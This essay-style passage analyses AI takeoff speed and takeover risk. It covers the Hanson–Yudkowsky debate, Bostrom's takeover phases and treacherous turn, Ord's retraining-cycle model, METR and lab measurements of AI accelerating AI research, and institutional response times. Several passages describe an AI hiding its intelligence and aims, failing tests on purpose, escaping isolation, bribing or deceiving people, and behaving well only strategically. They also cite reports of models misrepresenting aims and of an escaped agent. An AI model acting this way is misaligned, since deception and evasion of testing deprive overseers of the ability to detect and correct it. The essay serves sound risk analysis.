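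Yudkowsky then supposed that he was wrong about locality, and that a community of AIs traded improvements and advanced together. He thought people would still be in danger, because nobody could install the improvements in a human brain. People would be like a country that no one can invest in and that cannot adopt new technology. An AI that thought at close to computer speed would not spend a year of its own time explaining an idea to a person in exchange for an answer that was probably wrong. Yudkowsky expected that the AIs could easily coordinate to exclude people from their legal system. He also warned in the same post that people could not count on "warning, or time to react".

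Hanson thought the legal system would hold. He wrote that economists understand well enough how even thoroughly selfish creatures can cooperate. Future inhabitants would probably enforce limited property rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. Even people who produced nothing would then receive a tiny share of an immense income, which would be plenty to live on. This disagreement concerns step 2 of the argument, about what AIs will want and whether they will gain by robbing people, rather than step 3. It would remain even if both men agreed on how fast, how local and how visible the takeoff would be.

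### An economy that doubles every month

Hanson also forecast growth that was fast by ordinary standards. Economic growth had jumped to a much faster rate with the arrival of humans, then farming, and then industry, and he expected another such jump. Hanson guessed that the economy would then double every week to a month, though Yudkowsky gave Hanson's figure as one month. Hanson allowed a chance of between a quarter and a half that the historical pattern would not continue. In a later post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he described a transition lasting roughly a decade, after which the economy, which currently doubles about every fifteen years, might double "every few months or faster".

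At today's rate, the world economy grows by about 10 percent in the two years a parliament spends on a law. If the economy doubled every month, that growth would take four days, and if it doubled every week, about 22 hours. With monthly doubling, a law that still took two years would come into force after 24 doublings, when the economy would be almost 17 million times as large, if growth could continue that long.

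Everyone would know about this future, and it involves no seed AI, hidden project or single winner. It would still move much too fast for institutions working at their present speed, so it is an example of the pace reading from an author who rejected Yudkowsky's scenario.

Growth in output isn't dangerous by itself. Governments could spend the decade of transition preparing, and they might speed up too. A legislature of emulations running a thousand times as fast as human brains would get through two years of debate in under 18 hours. But biological people could not follow that debate, let alone vote in it, so a response quick enough to work would already have excluded them from the decision.

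Rapid growth also makes a short lead matter more. If capability doubles every month, a project three months ahead of its nearest rival is eight times as capable, and one a year ahead is thousands of times as capable. Hanson's estimate of a one-year lead applied to the race to build the first emulation, before growth sped up. Leads might shrink as everything else accelerated, but they would have to shrink a great deal to keep the leader close to its rivals.

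In a related objection, Shulman suggested that fast emulations might do a hundred years of study in eight hours, and that a project could copy a few loyal experts until it had millions of workers who began with exactly the same aims. Hanson replied that even twins fight and ideologues split into factions, so he doubted that early emulations would cooperate well enough to support a strong cartel. Neither had evidence about how emulations would behave, because none existed.

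### The brain in the basement

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated live in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had of theirs. Hanson argued that they would not. Before the debate, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40, and afterwards it favoured Hanson by 33 to 32. Hanson took little credit for the shift because he thought contrarians usually gained votes in such debates.

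The motion included the word "quickly", but it was chiefly about locality, meaning how much of the world the leaders would end up with. It did not mention secrecy. An unnoticed project matters to the question of locality because it would explain how one group could get so far ahead without anyone stopping it. The extreme case is "a brain in a box in a basement". On *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky Jun 2011*, a discussion page on the forum LessWrong, a reader contrasted that phrase with the US National Security Agency, which the reader thought showed how a secretive organisation can get ahead and stay ahead. Everyone knows that the agency exists, but few outsiders can judge what it can do. A large AI company could likewise keep its capabilities secret without hiding its existence.

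In December 2008, the two had argued over a scenario much like the basement one. Hanson commented that if manufacturing stayed spread around the world, an AI would find it harder to secretly build the equipment it needed to take over. Yudkowsky answered that the AI could invent cover stories, pay bribes and order proteins from laboratories without anyone raising an alarm. Hanson was struck by the assumption that a "week-old box" that had done nothing visible except order a few proteins by mail would know how to turn them into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world.

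A project in a basement has to produce for itself nearly everything that other projects get from suppliers, customers and published research, so Hanson's objections to locality also apply to this kind of secrecy. If progress depends on thousands of small insights from a large community, a small hidden team will not get far. The same objections are much weaker against a well-known company with thousands of staff. They also do not show that progress will be slow, because a large community can improve quickly too, as Hanson expected it to.

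Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about locality, so a reader can side with Hanson on that and still expect AI to change the world faster than governments can respond. Locality mainly affects what kind of response would be needed. If one project is far ahead, the first sign may come late, but a government that sees it has only one organisation to stop. If the whole economy is accelerating, people will see the signs early, but shutting down one organisation would not stop the growth, and the countries that profit from it would have to agree to slow it together.

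## What secrecy adds to the argument

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a project could hide from the outside world. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a takeover in which the machine also hides things from its builders. For this scenario, he assumes that a superintelligent machine wants power and has no rival of similar ability, and he divides the takeover into four phases.

### Bostrom's takeover sequence

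In the first phase, before criticality, researchers build a seed AI and do most of the work of improving it. Any secrecy at this stage would come from the researchers rather than the machine. Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project they thought was close to a takeoff, so researchers would have a reason to make their project look unimportant. They could use an ordinary software business as a front, and only skilled people who read the code would find out what the code was for.

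The second phase, recursive self-improvement, begins when the machine becomes better at designing AI than its programmers. By the end, the machine is far better than people at strategy, persuasion, hacking and research. Bostrom doesn't mention concealment when he describes this phase. Elsewhere in the book, though, he suggests that a machine might fail some of the harder tests on purpose, so that its progress doesn't alarm anyone.

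In the third phase, covert preparation, the machine works out a long-term plan. It may hide how intelligent it has become and pretend to be docile. If its programmers have kept it on an isolated computer, it may persuade someone to connect it to the internet, or escape on its own. It then gathers money and computing power, legally or illegally.

The fourth phase, open action, begins when the machine is strong enough that it no longer needs secrecy. It might attack people with weapons it has prepared, or it might ignore people and build so much that they have nowhere left to live.

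| Phase | What stays secret | From whom | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before criticality | The project's purpose, if its makers choose to hide it | Governments and rivals | The state might seize the project or close it |
| Self-improvement | Possibly the machine's true test performance | Its programmers | They might slow it down or stop it |
| Covert preparation | Its intelligence, its aims and its plan | Its programmers and everyone else | People could still defeat it |
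| Open action | Nothing, once the machine acts | Nobody | People can no longer defeat it |

The machine is already superintelligent when the third phase starts, so its programmers must have missed the second phase or failed to act on it. If they missed it, either the phase was very short or the machine hid its progress before it became superintelligent.

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's reasoning, derives the danger from three main premises: that a superintelligence could bring everything on Earth under its control, that intelligence doesn't determine goals, and that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire resources. Concealment is not one of them, but Bostrom needs it to answer the objection that careful developers would test the machine, see that something was wrong and stop.

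### The treacherous turn

Bostrom describes a *treacherous turn*, in which a machine cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter. When it becomes strong enough to win, it acts on its real aims without warning.

Suppose developers keep a new system in a sealed test environment and release it only if it behaves well. A system that shares their aims will behave well, but so will one with different aims if it understands that good behaviour will get it released. The developers therefore learn little from good behaviour about which kind of system they have.

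A simple calculation shows why such a machine would wait. Suppose it expects to get 30 percent of what it wants if it keeps cooperating, all of it if it seizes power, and none if it tries and fails. Without any change in its aims, it does better to cooperate when its chance of success is 10 percent and to try to seize power when the chance reaches 90 percent.

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher compared the idea of a treacherous turn to sceptical theism. Sceptical theists hold that suffering which looks pointless is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons that people cannot grasp. Danaher worries that no amount of good behaviour could rule out a treacherous turn. Taken seriously, the idea even allows that a dangerous AI already exists and is waiting to act.

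This complaint is fair if the machine never makes a mistake. Suppose developers think there is a 20 percent chance that their system has dangerous aims. If a dangerous system never reveals those aims, ten good test results leave the estimate at 20 percent. If it has a one-in-five chance of revealing them in each test, independently of the others, it will pass all ten only about 11 percent of the time, so ten good results lower the estimate to below 3 percent. Tests therefore provide evidence about systems that are bad at pretending, but less about more capable systems, even after a long record of good results from weak ones.

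One version of the treacherous turn involves no deception at the start. Bostrom imagines a machine whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant. Later it becomes intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make the sponsor happier. The programmers wrote the goal themselves, so it was never hidden, and the early good behaviour was not a pretence. The machine has a reason to hide its plan only if it thinks of the electrodes before it is strong enough to use them against the sponsor's will.

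### Removing the secrets one at a time

Secrecy in Bostrom's scenario covers three things. With a *hidden process*, people do not know that improvement is happening. The United States tried to keep the Manhattan Project secret in this way. With *hidden capability*, people may know that a system or organisation exists but not how able it is. British government cryptographers knew two of the most important ideas in modern encryption by the early 1970s, before academics published them in 1976 and 1978. With *hidden aims*, people do not know what the system is trying to do.

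Suppose first that the public knows the machine is improving. Governments then have a chance to step in early, but seizing the project would not by itself change the machine's goals. Rivals may not be able to catch up either. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine takes nine months to get from human level to doing most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to become superintelligent. A rival project six months behind could watch all of this happen, but when the leader finished, the rival's machine would still be three months from doing most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom's conclusion still holds, though outsiders have a better chance of preventing this outcome than if the project were secret.

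The conclusion also holds if everyone knows how capable the machine is, as long as its aims stay hidden. In that case, the machine can't conceal its ability by failing tests on purpose. Its makers might decide to restrict it above a certain level of ability, but only if they regarded ability as dangerous in itself. If they believe the machine shares their aims, a higher score is a reason to give it more work and more access.

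The argument depends more on hidden aims. If the programmers know early on that the machine would take over if it could, they have every reason to switch it off before it begins preparing covertly. The takeover could still happen if the machine's rise took only hours, or if the programmers wrongly thought they could contain it. They might also keep it running for fear of falling behind a competitor, much as Vinge expected governments to do.

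If nothing is hidden, people know that a hostile machine is improving and how far it has got. They lose control only if they respond too slowly, which is the case the pace reading describes, or choose not to respond.

### Slow takeovers need more secrecy

A takeoff that is over in a night needs no secrecy, but if it lasts for years, the machine has to hide something or rely on people not to act. Preparing for a takeover might take years even if the thinking did not. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a forum post from 2018, argues that a machine able to defy governments would need computing centres, power supplies, raw materials and factories, as well as lawyers to obtain the permits. The post uses the many years or even decades this would take as an argument against a fast takeoff, but the estimate also suggests how long the machine might have to keep its secret. One reader replied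 that self-copying nanotechnology could start from a tiny amount of material and multiply within days. Another calculated that extracting enough raw material for the first reader's scenario would be hard to miss.

Much of the preparation could happen in the open, however. A company that builds data centres applies for permits under its own name, and nobody is suspicious if its business looks ordinary. A reader of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* thought people would happily trade with a misaligned AI as long as it didn't look like a villain. A slow takeover would therefore depend mostly on hiding the AI's aims, and much less on hiding its activity.

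IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* describes an extreme case, in which a machine that does not age could favour restraint and concealment for far longer than people normally plan ahead. But waiting is also risky for the machine, because it gives people more time to study how such systems work, and its owners will probably replace it with a newer model long before then. Bostrom suggests that a machine might not mind being terminated if it expected its successor to have similar goals. A plan lasting decades might depend on many successive models sharing similar goals.

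### Hidden aims and public progress

Bostrom's main illustration of the treacherous turn takes place almost entirely in public. Over years and decades, AI systems come to run trains, cars and military vehicles. Occasionally a driverless truck hits oncoming traffic, or a drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the systems' poor judgement, and the public debates regulation. Companies respond by building smarter systems, which have fewer accidents.

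In one scenario, people conclude from years of data that smarter AI is safer AI. A research group then tests a much more general machine in a sealed environment. The machine behaves perfectly, so the group prepares to release it, but this time the good behaviour may be strategic. Anyone who followed the news would have known about the progress that led up to the machine and still have drawn the wrong conclusion about its aims.

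This is possible because a test of ability doesn't measure aims. If a model writes a working program, that shows it can program, but not whether it would write an equally good program for a purpose its users would hate. If a company publishes every score, the date of every training run and the computing power it used, outsiders will know a great deal about the process and the model's capability without learning what the model would do if nobody could stop it.

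In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson likens the worst failures of control over AI to military coups, or to managers who steal from a firm's owners. He finds this fairly reassuring, since such failures usually do not threaten the rest of the world. But a coup also shows that an officer can gain power openly while hiding their aims. The whole army knows when an officer becomes a general and how many troops the general commands, and the government may have approved each promotion because the officer seemed loyal.

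Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that leading models sometimes misrepresent their aims or understate their abilities, at least in test settings. A model that does this occasionally and gets caught is much less capable of deception than one that could keep up a pretence for years.

### Would the owners notice?

Hanson objects to the secrecy in the classic story mainly because it requires remarkably inattentive owners. In *AI risk, again*, a March 2023 blog post, he argued that the decade-long transition he forecast would leave plenty of time for the ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal problems with an AI's aims. He also remarked that the chatbots of the day were nothing like the self-improving agents with hidden intentions that people feared. Models now write much of the code at the companies that build them, which brings them closer to that description, but hidden intentions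 are still the hardest part of it to check.

In his Quillette essay, published in April, Hanson wrote that he expected owners to pay attention because testing is cheap and organisations are liable for the damage and embarrassment their AIs cause. He accepted that AIs might behave deceptively when they could get away with it. He wrote that people do too, which is why we test people in unusual situations and watch them more closely when circumstances change quickly.

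He then listed what the "foom" story assumes, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion *[Linkpost] What are reasonable AI fears?*. In this story, an AI finds a much faster way to improve itself, and the method works on a very wide range of tasks and over many orders of magnitude. The AI somehow turns from a tool into an agent with its own goals, which change radically as it grows. Hanson thought it quite unlikely that owners who tested and monitored a very profitable AI "would not even notice such radical changes". He put the probability of the whole scenario at much less than 1 percent.

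Listing the conditions a scenario requires is a good argument against it if the conditions are independent. Five independent conditions with a 30 percent chance each have about a 0.2 percent chance of all holding. But if the first has a 30 percent chance, and each of the others has a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones hold, the combined chance is about 7 percent. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the same passage appeared under *[Linkpost] What are reasonable AI fears?*, suspected that at least two of Hanson's conditions tend to occur together. A machine that can improve itself would probably make sudden progress and become better at many things at once.

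One of the conditions, that the AI's goals change as it grows, may be unnecessary. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that the goals may have been wrong from the beginning. The owners would then have no change to notice, and would have to find a fault that had been present from the start in a system that had always worked well. Another reader thought GPT-4 was clearly aligned and unlikely to be deceiving everyone. That was a sensible judgement about a model from 2023, but it doesn't show what a more capable model would do.

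Several readers of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* doubted that testing was as good as Hanson believed. One wrote that developers have little idea what their models can do before or during training, or for some time afterwards. Another recalled two serious flaws in software that much of the internet relied on. Heartbleed, in an encryption library, went undiscovered for about two years, and Log4Shell, in a logging tool, for about seven. Only one or two people had maintained the encryption library, so a dangerous flaw could come from a small, poorly funded team as easily as from a large company.

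These examples do not show that owners would miss a rapid rise in ability. Both flaws went unnoticed because they had no visible effect until someone exploited them. A machine that becomes a thousand times more able will probably show it, unless it deliberately holds back. The examples are more relevant to hidden aims, which may also have no visible effect until circumstances trigger them.

According to the same discussion, businesses track their revenue closely, so if customers became unhappy with an AI and left, its owner would soon investigate. But an AI that was waiting for its chance would have good reason to keep customers happy. Its owner would see sales rise and might well take that as a sign that the AI was safe.

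The best point from Hanson's side is that a machine's superintelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice its early growth, because it was not yet superintelligent. This is a problem for Bostrom's second phase unless the growth is very fast. It is less of a problem for the idea that a machine could hide its aims, since a machine might need only modest ability to work out that it should behave well during a test.

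One respondent thought the explanation didn't need superintelligence. People training a model with a new design might not notice its growing ability, or might notice and fail to stop it. Another reader expected that once a company had a system that could do valuable things nobody else could, its executives and board would feel compelled to use it. In that case the owners would know what was happening, and the outcome would depend on how much time they had before each new improvement.

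## How long an improvement cycle takes when models must be retrained

How much time people have before each improvement depends on what it takes to make a better model. Nobody can improve a neural network by editing a few lines of code, as Yudkowsky's seed AI would improve itself. A network's abilities depend on billions of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, a computer runs the network on an example, measures the error in its output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Each skill ends up spread across many weights, and each weight contributes to many skills, so an engineer who changes a few weights by hand will probably either make no noticeable difference or damage something else.

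An AI can edit the training program, but the edit helps with further research only once the company has trained a successor and put it to work. A full cycle has four parts:

1. *Ideas.* Researchers, or the AI systems helping them, think of changes to the data, the network's design or the training method.
2. *Experiments.* They try the changes on small models, because a full-sized run costs too much to spend on an untested idea.
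3. *Training.* The company trains a full-sized model with the changes that worked.
4. *Testing.* Staff find out what the new model can do and whether it is safe to use.

Suppose these take one, two, two and one months. An AI that produced ideas instantly would shorten the cycle only from six months to five. If it sped up both ideas and experiments tenfold, the cycle would still take 3.3 months. Companies can overlap the parts and use a new model internally before releasing it, but thinking faster does not by itself make a training run finish sooner. It may still produce better ideas in the same six months, so that each cycle brings a larger gain.

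### Ord's condition for infinite growth

Ord separates these two effects. He calls the length of the *n*th cycle its *generation time*, *T*~n~, and writes *A*~n~ for the system's ability after *n* cycles. The gain from the next cycle is Δ*A*~n~ = *A*~n+1~ − *A*~n~. Most earlier models treat improvement as continuous, as if every gain fed back immediately. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. With the two 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are short enough to ignore, whereas the steps in AI development can last months or years.

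Ord then proves that ability reaches infinity by a finite date, which mathematicians call a *singularity*, if and only if two things are true:

Σ*T*~n~ is finite, and ΣΔ*A*~n~ is infinite

Ability passes every level by a certain date if the cycle times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, because infinitely many cycles then finish by that date. If the cycle times add up to infinity, only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, ability never rises by more than that total, however many cycles there are.

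If every improvement cycle takes six months and squares ability, an ability of 2 grows to 4, then 16, then 256, and exceeds 10^19 after three years. But ability remains finite on every date, however large the gains per cycle, because only two cycles fit into each year.

Now suppose that each cycle takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's model, and that ability starts at 1 and gains only one unit per cycle. The cycle times add up to a year:

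6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + ... = 12 months

The gains add up to infinity, so this process has a singularity at the end of the twelfth month. One second earlier, though, only 24 cycles have finished and ability is 25. If every cycle took at least a day, ability would be about 9 near the end of the year and would then rise by one unit a day.

Ord gives a more extreme pair of examples. In one process, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n* as long as the first, and every cycle multiplies ability *A* by 2^*A*. It has no singularity, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., is infinite. In the other, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n*^1.01 as long as the first and adds only 1/*n* to ability, but it does have a singularity. If the first cycle takes a year and ability starts at 1, the process without a singularity passes a 600-digit number in 25 months, while the one with a singularity takes about a century. So proving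 that AI progress has no singularity would not prove that it is slow.

### Loops of seconds, months and decades

AI can improve AI through several loops at once, and Ord estimates that their cycles range from seconds to decades. An AI can redesign its *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the long first stage of training, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on chips, could take decades.

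The short loops are the closest thing today to a seed AI, but a scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research. Ord expects that an agent that kept rewriting its own scaffold would find some improvements and then run out, because the model inside would stay the same. In terms of the theorem, the total cycle time could be finite, but the total gain would be finite too. Pretraining might keep producing gains for much longer, but its cycles cannot keep shrinking towards zero.

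AI can still make retraining faster. Ord discusses a proposal by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which each model slightly speeds up the training of the next. If every cycle made training 1.3 times as fast, a run of 100 days would take 27 days after five cycles. Ord expects such reductions to stop at some minimum time. If each cycle raises ability by a constant proportion, he thinks an explosion might then go through these phases:

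| Phase | Who does the research | Cycle time | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | Set by human work | Exponential |
| 1 | People and, increasingly, AI | Falling towards machine speed | Faster than exponential |
| 2 | AI | At its minimum | Exponential, at a much higher rate |
| 3 | AI | At its minimum | Slowing to a plateau |

The speed of phase 2 depends on the minimum length of a cycle. If each cycle makes a system 10 percent more able, two cycles a year make it 21 percent more able. A one-week minimum would allow 52 cycles a year, making the system about 142 times as able.

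The gains may also shrink, because later ideas are harder to find. Ord borrows an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work, and *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does the research, its labour is its computing power *C* times its efficiency, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into the equation gives

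d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*)

Growth is faster than exponential if *λ* is greater than *β*, that is, if AI labour adds more than the growing difficulty of ideas takes away. Ord points out that *A* in this model is efficiency, not intelligence. The model therefore describes an explosion in the amount of research labour and leaves out any gains from the AI becoming smarter.

The kind of growth under way would be hard to identify from early data. Suppose ability grows by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued for a year, ability would be about 310 times its starting level, but the curve would still have no singularity. Ord adds that whether a process has a singularity depends on its whole course, so measurements over a limited period can't show whether there is one.

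How fast progress appears also depends on how it is measured. A system that fails one task in ten completes about ten tasks per failure, and one that fails one in a thousand completes about a thousand. For a system that never failed, tasks per failure would be infinite, but the system would only be perfectly reliable at those tasks. Ability may also level off well below any limit on intelligence, for example because the training data lack information about some subject.

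### Measurements at three companies

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public measurement of AI's effect on its own development, and the source of the estimate that Anthropic made two years' progress in one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

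METR relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

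METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If so, the central estimate implies that progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Readers cannot check all of this because of Anthropic's redactions.

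*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. With only the public models, an observer could argue that one model had jumped ahead while the underlying pace stayed the same. Mowshowitz also notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so an informed observer underestimated the pace even though the process was publicly known.

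Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

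OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well AI agents did tasks that the company's researchers gave them. In October the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. Researchers decide which tasks to hand over, so the rise since March may partly reflect their choices. If they handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, the figures understate their improvement.

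Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

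A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index, but the two are compatible. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may have kept the pace steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The companies also measured different things, so their results do not show which company is furthest along.

Progress at twice the pace could mean cycles half as long, gains twice as large, or some of both. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, based on METR's tests of public models, that ability is also becoming harder to measure.

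### Does retraining defeat the argument?

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues that a loop which depends on data centres, budgets and human decisions isn't self-improvement. He says that experiments in self-improvement have produced modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people devised every major advance in model design between 2023 and 2025. In his view, companies buy progress with resources that people control. He points out that yearly research spending rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

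The MMLU figures are weak evidence of diminishing returns because scores cannot exceed 100. If a model family scored 60, 80, 90 and then 95, it would halve its errors each time, but its gains would shrink from 20 points to 10 to 5. El Louadi also wrote in November 2025, only a month into the period in which METR measured faster progress. METR found that compute growth does not explain the acceleration, which counts against the idea that companies achieved it just by buying more compute.

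His claim about autonomy is better supported. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the longer tasks, and people are involved in most of Google DeepMind's code changes. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* identifies poor performance on open-ended research as an unresolved bottleneck, but leaves open whether full automation depends on removing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also says that no AI can yet design and develop its own successor without people. It accepts that AI may never be able to do this, but warns that the ability "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

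These facts are a strong objection to the surprise reading. A model that needs months of training in a data centre will not go from modest ability to superintelligence overnight by editing its own code, unless scaffolds or some other fast loop can produce far more improvement than Ord expects. The pace reading doesn't require an AI that works alone, since people can approve every training run and still produce capable systems faster than they can learn to control them.

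Retraining might make the problem harder if each new model makes a larger advance. Suppose a company releases a model every six months. If research speeds up fivefold and the release schedule stays the same, each model will bring as much progress as two and a half years did before. Ord warns that such larger jumps would remove society's chance to learn from the harm that systems of intermediate ability cause.

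### How much do experiments slow things down?

Luuk's objection about the time experiments take comes with a formula. Suppose an AI picks the best available idea with probability *b* and otherwise picks at random, and suppose a share *q* of all ideas would work. Each test then succeeds with probability

*b* + (1 − *b*)*q*

If 5 percent of ideas would work, an AI with *b* = 0.9 succeeds in 90.5 percent of its tests, and one with *b* = 0.1 in 14.5 percent, so the better AI makes progress about 6.2 times as fast. As good ideas become rarer, this ratio rises towards a limit of 0.9/0.1 = 9, because the better AI saves only the time it would otherwise spend testing bad ideas. Luuk concludes that where progress requires physical experiments, greater ability would produce "an explosion in slow motion", with major breakthroughs taking months or years.

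Luuk calls a takeoff fast if it lasts anywhere from minutes to a couple of weeks, and his argument works well against fast takeoffs that need new physical technology. But even in his simulation of slow physical experiments, the highly intelligent agent finished 8.9 times as quickly as the ordinary one. At that rate, ten years of research would take about thirteen and a half months. The exact ratio depends on the values of *b* that Luuk chose. The formula also assumes that the agent runs tests one at a time, whereas a large organisation can run many at once.

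Most AI research experiments run on computers, so they avoid the delays of physical tests but still have to wait for computing power. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, examined Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Research output need not have grown eightfold, because coding is only part of the job. Assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa estimated in every model that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

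Cotra worked in the other direction, from the doubled pace to the speed-up of researchers that must lie behind it. Companies make models more capable by using more computing power and by finding better methods. If each had contributed half of the earlier progress, and computing power kept growing as before, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total:

½ + 3 × ½ = 2

Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumed the two matter equally, which makes the pace of discovery proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling that pace with the same computing power therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range was four to nine times the labour, rising to perhaps ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

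In this model, researchers who work ten times as fast make AI progress only about twice as fast, so experiments severely limit the effect. The tenfold figure is uncertain because Cotra derived it from METR's estimate and some simple assumptions. Anthropic staff informally reported a similar speed-up of about twelve times, but people can misjudge their own productivity.

Cotra also noted that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That goes well beyond the evidence, because a single year of data, compatible with anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, is little help in judging whether the pace will keep rising. But progress would also matter if it simply stayed at twice the old pace.

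### "Not overnight" and "not dangerously fast"

AI is unlikely to improve enormously overnight, because of the need for retraining and experiments. Ord insists that this doesn't make the process safe. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve of progress, each year would bring ten years of progress at the old pace.

Even the doubling that METR estimated could make a safeguard arrive too late. Suppose a dangerous ability is eight years away at the old pace, and people need five years to develop a safeguard against it. The safeguard would then be ready three years early. If AI progress doubles in speed but work on the safeguard doesn't, the ability arrives after four years and the safeguard is a year late. If AI also doubles the speed of work on the safeguard, the safeguard takes two and a half years and is ready in time.

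Ord thinks AI would probably speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. The latter includes safety research, discussion within companies and society's efforts to understand and respond. AI can help with safety experiments much as it helps with other experiments, but it is less clear that it can make a parliament reach agreement twice as fast.

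## How long people and institutions take to respond

Some institutions respond much faster than parliaments, and others much more slowly. A stock exchange can halt trading in seconds, while governments have discussed autonomous weapons for thirteen years without agreeing on a single rule. Such cases are easier to compare if we measure the three parts of the response time *R* separately: noticing, deciding and acting. Noticing lasts from the first detectable sign until a person or body that could respond realises there may be a danger. Deciding lasts until that person or body commits to a response, and acting lasts until the response takes effect. In a fire, for example, a smoke alarm shortens noticing, a rule that everyone leaves when it rings shortens deciding, and a clear staircase shortens acting.

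| Response | Time taken | Longest part |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause in futures trading, 2010 | About 13½ minutes from the start of a large sale | Noticing |
| OpenAI stops an escaped agent, September 2026 | Under 3 hours | Acting |
| OpenAI finds the agents behind a break-in, July 2026 | 16 days after a related outage | Noticing |
| First UK lockdown, 2020 | 52 days from the first confirmed cases | Deciding |
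| California's AI incident law | About 23 months, including a vetoed bill | Deciding |
| EU rules for high-risk AI | Over 6½ years, with the proposed postponement | Deciding and acting, about equally |
| International rules on autonomous weapons | 13 years so far | Deciding |

### Automatic responses

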